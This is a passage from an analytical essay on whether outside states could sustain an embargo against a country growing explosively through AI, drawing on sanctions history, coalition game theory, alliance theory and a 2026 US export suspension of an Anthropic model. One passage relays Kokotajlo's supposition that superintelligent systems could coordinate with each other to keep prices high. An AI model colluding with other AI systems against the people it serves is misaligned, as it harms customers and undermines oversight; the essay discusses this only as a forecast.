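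Germany never imposed the embargo, but Russia cut its deliveries in stages over the summer and stopped the main pipeline at the end of August. Benjamin Moll, Moritz Schularick and Georg Zachmann revisited the debate in *The Power of Substitution* (2023). German gas use had fallen by about a fifth, and other suppliers had replaced much of the Russian gas. Energy-intensive production dropped sharply, but industrial production as a whole dropped much less, and Germany got through the winter without the predicted collapse.

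Germany's experience was an imperfect test of the forecast. Russia's cut-off came months later than the embargo the economists had modelled, which gave Germany a summer to fill its gas stores, and the government spent heavily to soften the price rise. The economists were still much closer to the actual outcome than the people who told them substitution was impossible.

Germany's loss of Russian gas is a better guide to the effects of losing ordinary goods than to the effects of losing those an AI leader could withhold. Norwegian gas heats a house as well as Russian gas, but a European company that lost access to Nvidia's chips would find no equivalent.

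### How the bill falls across a coalition

An embargo can cost one member of a coalition a lot even if it costs the coalition little on average. Chowdhry, Hinz and colleagues (2023), in *Brothers in Arms*, studied this for the sanctions on Iran in 2012 and Russia in 2014. They used trade data to estimate how much the sanctions raised the cost of trade in each industry. They then put these estimates into a model of the world economy in which industries buy from one another across borders, so that they could add or remove countries from the coalition and recalculate every country's losses.

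The sanctioning countries raised Iran's loss by 20% and Russia's by 12% by acting together rather than alone. Joint action lowered their own losses from sanctions on Russia but raised their losses from sanctions on Iran, because the coalition had stopped buying Iranian oil and gas. Members that produce little oil have to find it elsewhere, and a larger coalition has more of them looking at once.

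The same researchers calculated that members would have to transfer $2.9 billion among themselves to equalize their losses from the Iran sanctions, and $4.9 billion for the Russia sanctions. Relative to their economies, Greece, South Korea and Turkey would receive the most for Iran, and Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia would be among the main recipients for Russia. A summary of the published version, *Economists reveal the costs of sanctions* (2024), gives only $591 million for Iran. That figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of the summary, in which the American, British and Canadian payments for both cases add up to more than the two totals combined.

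The sums are small on either figure. Julian Hinz, one of the researchers, argued in a press release on idw, a German science news service, that such payments could make coalitions last longer. A later section covers how unequal costs split coalitions.

Compensation would be harder in an embargo on an AI leader, partly because the losses would be larger. The sanctions of 2014 covered a few sectors of a middle-sized economy, and compensation for them would have come to less than half of ASML's 2024 sales in China. Funding could also be harder to find. The United States would have been by far the largest contributor, at about $4.4 billion for the two cases together, and it would not contribute if it were the target.

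### What the leader could take away

States that impose an embargo can't control how the embargoed country retaliates, and it can target people who had nothing to do with the embargo. When the European Union and the United States restricted finance and oil technology for Russia in 2014, Russia banned most food imports from them, and Polish apple growers lost their biggest foreign market.

If the embargoed country were the United States, it would have more exports it could withhold in return. *Krugman, Fable 5, and Europe in Decline?* (Dubach, 2026) lists some of what Europe gets from the United States: the processors that train and run AI, about 70% of its cloud computing, and chip-design software, where two American firms hold more than 90% of the market. The US government could also block shipments of the light source that ASML builds in San Diego. ASML would then lose its EUV sales to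 South Korea and everyone else, on top of the American and Taiwanese sales that the Dutch had already given up.

Most of this retaliation would also hurt American companies, since Europe is a large market for cloud computing and software. That gives the leader a reason to threaten more retaliation than it carries out. But both governments would know that a country growing at 30% a year replaces a lost market much faster than a country growing at 1% replaces a lost supplier.

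### Who would earn the gains from AI?

Losing access to the leader's AI could hurt the embargoing states more than all the other losses combined, or hardly at all. It depends on how much of the gain from that AI would otherwise have gone to them.

Davidson expects much of the growth from AI to go to other countries. He argues in the Forethought essay that AI supplies thinking, which is worth most when combined with labor, machines and raw materials, and most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. American AI would therefore tell German workers, for example, how to use German machines to build better ones, including robots that can build more robots. Those robots, and most of the robots they built, would be in Germany.

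Who gets the profit depends on how many companies sell the AI. Suppose an AI service would raise a German factory's profit by €100 million a year and costs €10 million to supply. If several American companies offer much the same service, they undercut each other until the price is near €10 million, and the factory keeps nearly €90 million. If there is only one seller, it can charge almost €100 million. An embargo would therefore cost the factory nearly €90 million a year if the sellers compete, but hardly anything if there is only one. Either way, the factory is in Germany, and Davidson adds that the German government can tax what it produces.

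Kokotajlo doubts that the outside states would keep much of the gains from trade. He expects few competing AI companies, and he thinks superintelligent systems would be clever enough to coordinate to keep prices high unless very strict regulation prevented it. He compares the situation to the world in 1500, when most labour and raw materials were outside Europe. Several European nations and companies competed for them, but the people who supplied them did not get most of the gains. Africans and Indians likewise did not get most of the gains from the mines, plantations and railways that Europeans later built on their land.

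He accepts that a government able to tax the new factories would collect a substantial share, but he worries that the money couldn't buy the best AI and machines. In his scenario, the leading company keeps those for itself and sells the second-best, so outside states grow rich by their past standards but still fall hopelessly behind.

Davidson agreed that the colonial comparison was chilling. As an argument about markets, the comparison is weaker than it sounds, because European powers took a great deal by force, and African and Indian producers often had no choice of buyer. A German manufacturer that can choose between several American suppliers is in a different position, as long as the United States doesn't coerce Germany. For now there are several suppliers, and companies outside the United States are earning well from the AI boom, as Singapore's growth shows. But these earnings come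 from helping to build AI, so they are weaker evidence of who would profit once AI could do most of the work itself.

If Davidson is right, an embargo would cost the outside states years of fast growth and would be mostly unnecessary, because the leader would already be spreading its new industry around the world. If Kokotajlo is right, the outside states have much more to fear from the leader and would lose much less by refusing to trade with it.

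Governments would have to decide whether to impose an embargo before they knew which view was right, and the evidence might later change. Competition between AI companies would make the early years resemble the scenario Davidson describes. If one company then pulled far ahead, outside states could discover that their share of the gains had depended on competition from its rivals.

A model of ordinary trade suggests how much an embargo can cost when importing goods also spreads knowledge. *The Impact of Geopolitical Conflicts on Trade, Growth, and Innovation* (2022) simulates a split between a Western and an Eastern bloc, with India in the Eastern one. India loses 1 to 2% of its welfare if the split only makes goods more expensive, but 7 to 10% once the model includes what Indian producers learn from high-quality foreign inputs. Russia's loss hardly changes, because it starts out richer than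 India and buys fewer inputs from the West. If AI spreads in a similar way, countries that are far behind and buy a lot from the leader would lose the most.

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The United States has already shown how fast it can withdraw AI from foreigners. On 9 June 2026 the American company Anthropic released a model called Claude Fable 5 to the public and offered Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, to a limited group. At 5:21 pm on 12 June it received a government order to suspend both models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers that day, which its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says was the only way to be sure of complying.

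The government issued the order because it believed that users could get round Fable 5's safeguards against misuse, a weakness Anthropic called minor. But the same tool would work equally well to retaliate against an embargo. The Commerce Department imposed the rule by private letter, according to Ghaffary and Eastland in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called it the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The firm warned that companies had built such models into sales systems and programming tools that could call them automatically, so a ban would affect much more than people's use of chat windows.

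Washington eased some of the restrictions on Mythos 5 on 26 June, as Ghaffary and Eastland reported. This let a select group of American companies and government agencies use the model, according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. The first cut-off had affected Americans and foreigners alike, but the government could choose who regained access first. A leader that wanted to punish one country and reward another could use the same method.

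Three days after the order, the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called it a significant step towards normalising such cut-offs of foreign users.

The measured damage was small. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 software developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the ban, and compared them with 8,908 who had used an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, and never Fable 5. It measured the share of developers' proposed code changes that became part of a project within seven days. That share was 1.4 percentage points higher with access to Fable 5 than without it, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher, so the true effect could easily be zero. The developers didn't slow down either, proposing about 4.8 changes a day before the release and 5.0 during the ban.

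There are good reasons not to read much into this. More than nine in ten changes already went through before Fable 5 existed, so there was little room for improvement. The developers also approved nearly all of their own work, and they had had the new model for only three days, which was too short to reorganise anything around it.

Above all, they lost one model and kept the next best. Opus 4.8 was named in three quarters of their changes during the ban, and it had scored 69% on a standard programming test, compared with 80% for Fable 5. Gordon (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that foreign users could also have turned to Chinese models that anyone may download. If the government had withdrawn every American model at once, those would have been the main alternative. How much users would lose by switching to them depends on how far the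 leader's AI is ahead of everyone else's, and the case for an embargo assumes that this lead has become very large.

An embargo would also cost the outside states more the longer they waited to impose it. A programmer can change models in an afternoon, but if a country's factories have come to run on the leader's AI, they might stop when the service does.

### One bad year or several slow ones

Trade losses and forgone growth add up differently, as this example with invented figures shows. An outside state has an output of 100 and would grow by 2% a year without the leader's AI. Joining an embargo costs it 5 in lost trade in the first year, roughly the proportion that Irwin found for 1808. The loss then ends because its firms have found other customers and suppliers. The embargo lasts three years, during which the state also goes without the leader's AI. The table shows what the state gives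 up, depending on how fast it would have grown with that AI.

| Growth with the leader's AI | Output forgone over three years | Shortfall in the third year |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 3 | 1.5% |
| 3% | 6 | 3% |
| 6% | 25 | 11% |
| 20% | 125 | 39% |

The first row is close to Kokotajlo's view, in which the leader keeps nearly all of the gain, and there lost trade is the larger cost. The two costs are equal when AI would have added about 0.8 percentage points a year to the country's growth. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected rapid AI progress to add about one point to American growth. A country that would have gained that full point would lose slightly more from the missed growth than from the lost trade. The last row uses the outside states' starting rate from the previous section's example. At that rate, the country would give up more than a year of its present output.

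The loss from forgone growth also lasts longer than the loss of trade. The trade loss ends with the embargo after a year, but the country in the third row is still 11% poorer at that point, and it stays poorer until it catches up.

A government that feared for its country's independence might accept even the cost in the last row, though it would have trouble telling that it was bearing that cost. The lost trade would appear in the first year's statistics, and the firms and towns that lost it could be named. The missing growth would show up in statistics only if a neighbouring country stayed out of the embargo and grew at the faster rate.

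## Would outside states resist the leader or side with it?

An embargo would be a form of what political scientists call balancing, which means arming or joining with others to check a powerful or threatening state. A country that stayed out would be siding with the leader or refusing to choose. Siding with the strongest or rising power, for safety or for gain, is called bandwagoning, while keeping ties with rival powers to avoid depending on either is called hedging.

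Governments would balance against a country that is about to outgrow everyone else only if they saw its growth as a threat and minded falling behind even while they were getting richer themselves. They would also have to act together. There are reasons to doubt that these conditions would hold, and those reasons are much stronger if the leader is the United States.

### Power, distance and intentions

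Stephen Walt argued in *The Origins of Alliances* (1987) that states balance against threats, not just against power. How threatening a state is also depends on how close it is, how much of its strength it could use to attack, and how aggressive its intentions seem. He studied 36 alliances formed in the Middle East between 1955 and 1979 and found that states balanced against a threat far more often than they sided with it. His theory can also explain why most of the rich industrial countries allied with the United States during the Cold War, although it was stronger than the Soviet Union. On his account, the Soviet Union was the greater threat because its army was in the middle of Europe, while the American army had to cross an ocean.

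Explosive growth would immediately increase the leader's power, but it wouldn't change how far it is from other states or make the leader look more aggressive. A country that grew by 30% a year while selling cheap medicines and respecting its neighbours' borders might frighten few governments. That could change as its new factories began to make weapons, since robots that can build cars can also build drones. Distance would give other states little protection against cyberattacks.

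If Walt is right, outside states would become alarmed only after the leader had turned its wealth into military strength, and by then it would probably be too late for an embargo to work.

### Whom do nuclear weapons protect?

Winter-Levy's remark that the United States can't dictate to North Korea rests on a more general argument. Before nuclear weapons, a country's ability to resist coercion depended on the size of its forces relative to the enemy's, and so on its population and economy. A country whose nuclear weapons can survive a first strike only needs to be able to destroy enough in return, not to match the enemy's forces.

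Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, made this case at greater length on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. They called nuclear deterrence a key check on what even very technologically powerful states can impose on others.

Davidson accepted that his essay should have dealt with this. He replied that the leader would eventually be able to disarm its rivals, but he called this reply speculative. Pimpale (2026) also argues, in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, that a large enough AI lead could let one nuclear power disarm another.

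Disarming a rival is much harder than outgrowing it. The leader would have to find nearly every submarine and mobile launcher at about the same time, and shoot down the missiles fired by any it missed. If it overlooked a single submarine, it could lose several cities. It would also have to trust a system that it could never fully test. A government with a secure nuclear arsenal can therefore wait longer to respond to the leader's growth than a government without one. It would have more reason to worry about new submarine sensors or missile defences than about growth figures. A Lawfare article predicts that countries would take great risks to keep their deterrent if advanced AI threatened it.

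The countries whose refusal to trade would matter most are the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which make the machines and chips that would be hardest to replace. None of them has nuclear weapons, and all but Taiwan have a formal promise of American protection. That promise would help them to join an embargo if China were the leader, but if the United States were the leader, they would be embargoing the country that protects them.

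Nuclear weapons also don't stop a richer country from buying up firms, withholding technology or setting the terms of trade. Russia's arsenal didn't prevent other countries from imposing sanctions on it in 2022.

### Would states mind falling behind?

A government that cares about its relative position may refuse a trade deal that would make both sides richer if the deal would also leave it further behind the other side. Duncan Snidal showed in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that this concern can prevent cooperation between two states, but that it weakens quickly as more states are added.

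In this example with invented figures, ten outside states can each sign a trade deal worth 4 to the state and 6 to the leader. Each state cares only about its relative position, so it subtracts the average gain of the other ten countries (the leader and the nine other outside states) from its own gain. The table shows the result for one outside state.

| | The other nine refuse | The other nine trade |
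|---|---|---|
| This state refuses | 0 | −9 |
| This state trades | 3.4 | −5.6 |

If the state and the leader were the only two countries, the state would score 4 − 6 = −2 from the deal and would refuse it. With eleven countries, the state does better by trading, whatever the others do. If it refuses, it loses 4 and lowers the average gain of the others by only 0.6. All ten outside states would be better off if they all refused, since each would then score 0 instead of −5.6. But each has a reason to trade, even though it cares only about its rank.

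The result depends on whom a government compares itself with. The example assumes the Dutch worry about Belgium's gains as much as the leader's. A Dutch government that compared itself only with the leader would count the deal as a loss of 2 and refuse it. With these figures, a state refuses if it gives the leader more than two thirds of the weight in its comparison. Snidal acknowledged that relative gains can still matter among many states when some are much larger than others, and a country growing explosively would be an extreme case of this. His result is therefore a better guide to the early years, when the leader is still one large economy among several.

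In Robert Powell's model in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991), states care about a gap in wealth because the richer state may later use force. They care much less if war would do the richer state too much harm. France could perhaps let the leader pull ahead for a while, because French nuclear weapons would still make an attack on France very dangerous. Japan has no nuclear weapons of its own to deter an attack.

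Joanne Gowa's work explains why states might still treat one leader differently from another. Trade makes a country more productive, which frees people and money for its armed forces. That extra strength makes both trading partners safer if they are allies, but if they are adversaries, it is a danger that private firms ignore when they decide what to sell. In *Power Politics and International Trade* (1993), Gowa and Edward Mansfield tested this on eighty years of trade between major powers, starting in 1905. Allies traded substantially more with each other than other pairs did, especially when two powers dominated the world rather than several.

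By this logic, an American ally would keep selling to the United States if it were the leader, but would be quicker to stop selling to China if China were. But the argument assumes that the alliance would last. None of the countries in Gowa and Mansfield's data had to consider how an ally would behave once it produced most of the world's output and no longer needed allies.

Governments have also kept trading with countries they feared. In *Trading with the Enemy* (1996), Peter Liberman examined Britain's trade with Germany before the First World War and American trade with Japan before the Second. Britain was Germany's largest export market in 1913, although the two countries had been in a naval arms race for more than a decade. The United States supplied most of Japan's oil until the summer of 1941, four years after Japan began its full-scale invasion of China. One reason governments keep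 trading in such cases is that other countries would take the business if they stopped.

Germany and Japan were growing far more slowly than 30% a year, so British and American officials could tell themselves they had time. An explosively growing leader would be harder to ignore. Still, these cases are evidence that fear of a rising rival isn't enough to make a government give up trade with it, since Britain kept trading with Germany until the two were at war.

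### Have states combined against the strongest?

The best statistical evidence comes from Levy and Thompson's *Balancing on Land and at Sea* (2010), which studied alliances among the great powers over the last five centuries. It compared the European system, where the strongest state was usually a land power with a large army, with the global maritime system, which was led by whichever state had the strongest navy. For each system, it measured how concentrated power was and whether the great powers formed alliances against the leading state or with it.

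In Europe, great powers often combined against a dominant land power. In the global system, they combined against the leading sea power much less often. When that power was further ahead, the coalitions against it were fewer and smaller, and more great powers allied with it than against it. An earlier paper, Levy and Thompson (2007), *Land Powers, Sea Powers, and the Evolution of Balancing*, reports that even in Europe the great powers combined against a leading land power only when it was approaching dominance.

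Levy and Thompson argue that armies can occupy a country and replace its government, while sea powers mostly want markets. The leading sea power is usually also the leading economy, as the Netherlands was in the seventeenth century and Britain in the nineteenth. Other countries may resent its terms of trade, but in Levy and Thompson's words, such resentments "pale in comparison to the threat of physical invasion". Great powers also had reasons to join the leading sea power, since it could help them against a neighbour and its trade made them richer.

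The United States fits this description well. It is far from most other great powers, it has the strongest navy, and its allies want its help against Russia or China. China has land borders with fourteen countries, including India and Russia. Its navy is growing, but its neighbours would judge it largely as a land power.

But an AI leader could outgrow these categories. Britain never came close to producing half of the world's output. Sea powers have also kept small armies partly because soldiers are expensive and voters dislike losing them. A country that could manufacture robot soldiers would not have that limit. It might still be as uninterested in its allies' territory as Britain was in Spain's, but a small army would no longer reassure those allies. The study also counts military alliances among great powers, so it doesn't show how often countries refused to trade with the leading power.

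Outside modern Europe, states often failed to unite even against an invading army. *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History* (Wohlforth, Little and colleagues, 2007) collected eight case studies covering more than 2,000 years and found no general tendency for states to restore a balance of power. In ancient China, the kingdom of Qin conquered its six rivals one after another, finishing in 221 BC. The rivals formed alliances several times, but Qin broke them up with bribes and separate deals. Rome took over the eastern Mediterranean partly because the kingdoms there kept fighting one another.

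The article attributes much of this to the familiar problems of states leaving others to resist and being unsure where the greatest danger lay until it was too late. How far a conqueror expanded depended more on its ability to govern what it had taken than on the resistance it met.

Eight case studies can't give a reliable failure rate, and none of the rising powers in them depended on a machine that only one neighbour could make. Still, the kings of ancient China couldn't stay united against Qin even while it was annexing their cities. Economic growth is a much less clear warning than conquest, so it's hard to be confident that modern governments would unite against a country because of its unusually high growth figures.

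### The profits of joining the leader

Randall Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, argued that states often side with a rising power for gain, because they want a share of what it wins, even when nobody is threatening them. Walt had defined bandwagoning as giving in to a threat, so he had looked for it among frightened states. Italy joined Germany in June 1940, when France was already collapsing and Mussolini expected a share of the victory for little effort. A state may also join because it thinks the stronger side represents the future, as some newly independent countries thought of communism in the 1950s.

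On this view, resisting a rising power (balancing) is a heavier burden than siding with it (bandwagoning), so states that are satisfied with what they have will balance only when they must. Balancing also tends to stop the rising power, whereas each state that sides with it makes it stronger and attracts the next.

The growth equation shows how that could happen to an embargo. As in the earlier example, the leader has an output of 60, the outside states have a combined output of 40, and k is 0.005. This time the outside output is split equally among eight states, giving each 5, a little more than Germany's share of world output today. Any of these states can leave the embargo and trade with the leader instead. All members of a trading bloc grow at the same rate, which depends on the bloc's total output. The table shows the initial growth rate of a state deciding whether to leave.

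| States that have already left | Growth if it stays | Growth if it leaves and the embargo halves the leader's k | Growth if it leaves and the embargo has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 16% | 33% |
| One | 17.5% | 17.5% | 35% |
| Two | 15% | 19% | 38% |
| Three | 12.5% | 20% | 40% |

If the embargo works, the first state to leave it grows more slowly than it would have by staying. The second neither gains nor loses. From the third state on, each gains by leaving, and the gain increases with every departure. If the embargo doesn't work, all eight states have a reason to leave on the first day.

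The leader could pay a state to be the first to leave the coalition. Making up the difference in growth would cost the leader about 0.3% of its output in the first year, far less than breaking up the coalition would be worth to it.

The calculation assumes that the leader shares its growth fully with any state that joins it. If Kokotajlo is right that the leader would keep its best AI and machines for itself, the last two columns are too high, perhaps by a lot. But the third column also assumes that the embargo remains equally effective after several states have left, which makes leaving look worse than it would be.

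A state can also join the leader because it sees no alternative. In *Modelling the Geopolitics of AI*, Alex Amadori and co-authors consider middle powers that are too weak either to compete in a race to superintelligence or to stop it. One remaining option is what they call the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with a superpower and hopes that the superpower will still respect its sovereignty after winning. The middle power also has to hope that the superpower can control the AI it has built, because the middle power will have little say in that.

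Siding with the leader is a poor bet, but it may be better than the alternatives available to a single country. If Denmark joined an embargo that failed, it would face a dominant leader that remembered it as an enemy. Siding with the leader would at least earn Denmark some goodwill, though Denmark couldn't enforce any promise the leader made.

Amadori and his co-authors don't recommend the wager. In a later paper they propose that middle powers sign a treaty to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence. Its members would start with export controls and move on to sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation as a country crossed agreed limits. The treaty would come into force only once its members had at least 20% of the world's output and 20% of its population, so that no government would have to confront a superpower almost alone. The European Union, India and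 Japan together could meet both conditions.

The threshold deals well with the fear of going first, but less well with the fact that some members would gain much more than others by accepting an offer from the leader. A coalition with a fifth of world output also couldn't outgrow the leader, so it would have to rely on controlling goods the leader needed. The authors themselves expect that even full isolation might fail once a superpower believed it was close to winning.

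### Pax Silica, WAICO and countries in both

The choices governments made in 2025 and 2026 give some idea of their starting positions. In December 2025 the US State Department launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply of AI chips, minerals and energy among countries it trusts. By October 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, an analysis by Assel Bitabar for the British defence think tank RUSI. In July 2026 China brought 29 governments together in Shanghai to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whose stated purpose is to promote safe AI and help poorer countries benefit from it.

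| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Led by | United States | China |
| Signatories | 25 | 29 |
| Some of the members | Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain, Australia, India, Israel, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates | Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan, Egypt, Laos |

The Pax Silica names come from *哈萨克斯坦成为地区首个正式加入Pax Silica国际倡议的国家*, a report by Kazakhstan's state news agency, Kazinform. The WAICO names come from The Astana Times' *Why Kazakhstan’s WAICO Membership Matters for Its AI Ambitions* (2026). *Kazakhstan Joins US-Led Pax Silica Initiative to Advance AI Economy* (Kemelova, 2026) reports that Germany, the Netherlands and the European Union also signed at Pax Silica's June summit.

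Nearly all the countries that could withhold chipmaking equipment or advanced chips from the United States have therefore joined an American supply group, Pax Silica, instead, as one would expect from Levy and Thompson's findings. But this isn't strong evidence about an embargo, because the American economy is growing at ordinary rates and a country that joins today is mainly looking for investment and secure supplies. Signing a declaration is also a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a market.

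Kazakhstan joined both groups within three weeks. RUSI's analysis attributes this to the country's needs. About half of Kazakhstan's export income comes from oil, and the government wants AI to become a new export industry, but it can't make the technology itself. Both of its national supercomputers run on Nvidia chips, and the first started late because Kazakhstan had to wait for an American export licence. Its planned data centre at Ekibastuz is supposed to hold 100,000 American processors, at a cost of $10 billion. Its two main Kazakh-language models are built on models that Meta published. China supplies other parts of the system, and Kazakhstan has proposed a "Digital Bridge" to China for research, technology transfer and digital trade, according to The Astana Times.

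In return, Kazakhstan can offer critical minerals, energy and its position between Europe and Asia, according to Kazinform. The government hopes to process more of the minerals at home and to make parts for batteries and semiconductors. WAICO gives Kazakhstan a say in international rules, and the country has offered to host the organisation's first meeting.

Qatar may also have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. Kazinform lists it as a member of Pax Silica, and The Astana Times names it among the countries that signed the WAICO agreement. But RUSI describes Kazakhstan as the only country in both groups, as does Azattyq Asia's *Pax Silica или WAICO*, from the Kazakh service of Radio Free Europe. More than half of the world's countries appear to have joined neither.

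Hedging works as long as neither superpower insists on a choice. That may already be changing, since Azattyq Asia refers to reports that Kazakhstan is being asked to decide. An embargo would force a choice, because the leader needs sellers and a country that keeps trading with both sides helps the leader, whatever its government says about neutrality. Kazakhstan mines about two fifths of the world's uranium, so an embargo on nuclear fuel would be much weaker if it kept selling to everyone.

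### If the United States led

American allies would probably side with the United States, at least at first. They depend on it for protection and have more to fear from Russia or China, and their companies earn a good deal from the American AI boom. Under Walt's theory, this could change if the United States began to look aggressive. President Trump's pressure on Denmark since early 2025 to give up Greenland, a clear sign of territorial ambition, has been a small test. Norway, Sweden and Finland joined Pax Silica anyway, so threats alone haven't driven these countries away, though an American attempt to seize territory by force might.

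China would have the strongest reasons to resist. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, published by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, examines the premise that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. It defines this loss as the fall of the Communist Party or the end of China's status as a great power. On this account, the threat to China depends on how far behind it would be. If Chinese AI stayed almost as good as American AI, the Chinese government would have much less to fear.

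China can compare itself with one obvious rival, a comparison that Snidal's many-state example leaves out. Because China controls rare earths, its own refusal to trade would make a difference. Its nuclear weapons give it some protection against retaliation, and perhaps also a reason to wait. Russia might join a Chinese embargo, but American allies would be unlikely to, because the United States protects them.

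Poorer countries would have less reason to care which country led. The American economy is already more than 200 times the size of Kenya's. If it grew to 2,000 times the size, Kenya's bargaining position in Washington would hardly change, but cheap American AI could transform Kenyan hospitals and farms. Most poorer countries would probably keep selling to the leader and ask for better terms. A few that supply an important mineral could ask for a lot.

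### If China led

If China were the leader, it would face more resistance than the United States would, because the United States is both its main rival and the country best able to organise an embargo. Japan and India have territorial disputes with China, and Taiwan fears an invasion. By all of Walt's measures, China would look more threatening to them than the distant United States does. Levy and Thompson's results for land powers also suggest that China would face more resistance.

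China has only one formal treaty ally, North Korea, but a coalition against it would still have gaps. Russia would probably stay out, although it might worry about its long border with a country growing so much faster. Southeast Asian governments trade heavily with China and have avoided taking sides for years. In the East Asian case that Wohlforth and colleagues included, smaller states mostly accommodated a dominant China for centuries and seldom tried to combine against it.

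India could be the most important undecided country. It has joined Pax Silica and fought China over their border, so it would have good reasons to join an embargo on a Chinese leader. But it kept buying Russian oil after 2022 despite American pressure. If the United States were the leader, India would probably keep trading with everyone.

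## Why do embargo coalitions break up, and when do they hold?

Many governments could want an embargo to succeed and still prefer that other countries give up the trade. If China were the country growing explosively, for example, India might be glad to see others slow it down, especially if India could keep trading with China in the meantime.

### What one more member adds

A state gains by joining only if the difference its own joining makes is worth more to it than the cost:

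q × V > c

V is the value to the state of stopping the leader, q is how much the state raises the chance of success by joining, and c is what it loses by joining.

Suppose twenty middle-sized states each value their independence at ten years of output. Each state that joins the embargo loses 5% of a year's output, about what Jefferson's embargo cost the United States, and raises the chance of success by 0.3 percentage points. That increase is worth only 3% of a year's output to the state, so it stays out. If all twenty joined, the chance would rise by six percentage points, and each would gain the equivalent of 60% of a year's output at a cost of 5%.

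A state that controls a chokepoint has more reason to join an embargo, because its decision can change the odds of success. If a Dutch ban on EUV machines raised those odds by ten percentage points, joining would be worth a year's output to the Netherlands. But the target country can make the same calculation, and it is much easier to bribe or threaten one important government than twenty unimportant ones.

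Sanctions coalitions usually form around the government that most wants the sanctions. In *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, Martin (1993) argues that other governments have an incentive to free ride on this government's efforts, and that it wins them over with threats or side payments on other issues. If China were the target, the United States would lead the coalition, as it has led many others. If the United States were the target, China would be the obvious candidate to lead, but it's hard to imagine Japan accepting China in that role.

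### Staying in while the leader's market grows

Members also have to decide, year after year, whether to stay. Game theory has a standard condition for this:

δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − P)

C is a member's yearly payoff while the embargo holds, T is its payoff in the year it breaks the embargo, and P is its yearly payoff after the embargo collapses. The weight δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much next year counts compared with this one. A member that stays gets C every year, worth C/(1 − δ) in total. A member that leaves gets T once and P from then on, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). The condition is met exactly when staying is worth at least as much as leaving.

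The table gives the lowest δ that keeps a member in when C is 3.

| Payoff from leaving (T) | Collapse is tolerable (P = 1) | Collapse means domination (P = −7) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 9 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 21 | 0.9 | 0.64 |

Explosive growth raises T, because a leader with a larger economy can buy more and pay more for what it lacks. If T starts at 5 and grows by 30% a year, it reaches 12 after forty months, the length of the embargo in the earlier worked example, and the required δ is 0.82. If the embargo halves the leader's growth rate to 15%, T reaches only 8 and the required δ is 0.71. An embargo is therefore easier to sustain if it slows the leader's growth.

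Fear of the leader has the opposite effect. A member that expects the leader to dominate it after the embargo collapses has a lower P, so it needs much less patience to stay. This helps the coalition if members have that fear before T has grown very large.

δ depends both on a government's patience and on how likely it thinks the embargo is to last. If a government values next year at 95% of this year, but sees a one-in-four chance that another member will wreck the embargo even if it stays in, its δ is about 0.71. With P at 1, it would stay if T were 5 but leave if T were 9, even though it is patient. Doubts about other members can therefore end an embargo that every member would have preferred to continue.

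The condition also assumes that one departure would end the embargo, but often it wouldn't. If Portugal left and the others carried on, Portugal would collect T every year and lose nothing, so it would leave however patient it was. The remaining members could keep Portugal in only by punishing it directly, which would also do them some harm.

Fearon (1998) argued in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states which expect a deal to last have more reason to keep it, but also more reason to haggle over its terms first. States negotiating a long embargo would argue about who gives up which exports, and the target country's economy would keep growing in the meantime.

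Stone, Slantchev and London (2008) combine free riding and repeated play in one model that predicts both how many states join an agreement and how much it requires of them. Governments can choose a small group with strict duties or a large one with loose duties. An embargo on the leader might need both wide membership and strict duties, at least for ordinary goods.

### One success in three, or one in twenty-three?

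In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered*, the best-known count of sanctions, Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007) scored 204 episodes from 1914 to 2000 and called 34% of them successes. Their standard was lenient, since the sender had to achieve only part of its aim and the sanctions had to contribute only modestly to that.

Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reviewed the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition. He attributed 18 of them to the use or threat of force. He found no evidence in another 8 that the target had made the concession, and he concluded that 6 were not economic sanctions and 3 were impossible to judge. That left 5 successes, or about 4% of the 115 cases.

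Kimberly Ann Elliott, who co-wrote the original study, disputed the recount, and Pape replied in *Why Economic Sanctions Still Do Not Work* (1998). Much of the gap between their counts arises because Elliott and her colleagues asked whether sanctions had helped, often alongside military pressure, whereas Pape asked whether they had worked by themselves. *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (Drezner 2003) gives a reason to think that the usual success rates are too low. A target that expects to give in has good reason to do so when threatened, before there are any sanctions for researchers to count.

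Neither rate gives the odds for an embargo on an AI leader. Pape distinguishes coercive sanctions, which aim to change a government's policy, from economic warfare, which aims to weaken a rival's economy and so its armed forces. In a strategic embargo, as he defines it, the sender withholds only critical goods to delay the rival's military progress. Outside states would be using economic warfare or a strategic embargo against the leader, and these can succeed without any concession if they gain enough time.

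In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, the category closest to this kind of embargo is attempts to impair an adversary's military potential, including those made during the two world wars. These attempts succeeded in 9 of 29 cases.

| Attempts to impair military potential | 9 successes | 20 failures |
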